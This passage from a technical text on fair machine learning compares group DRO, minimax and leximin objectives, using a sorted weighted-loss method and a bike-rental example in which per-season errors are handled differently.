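*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) describes a training method that could make such a test easier. The method sorts the group losses from highest to lowest and minimises a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the highest loss. Putting all the weight on the highest loss gives group DRO, and making each weight far larger than the next approximates leximin. The second condition can be demanding. In the earlier example with classifiers h_1 and h_2, the weighted sum selects the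 leximin model only if the weight on the highest error is more than 250 times the difference between the other two weights.

In the bike-rental data, Diana and colleagues found that winter and autumn had lower errors than the other seasons under the minimax model. Because they included season as a feature, a linear model can adjust its winter predictions without changing those for any other season. Once winter's error is below the maximum, the minimax rule does not require reducing it further, and their algorithm gives winter less and less weight relative to the seasons with the highest errors. Leximin would keep reducing winter's error as far as possible without raising the higher ones. That reduction might be large or too small to notice, as it might in datasets where the groups are people.
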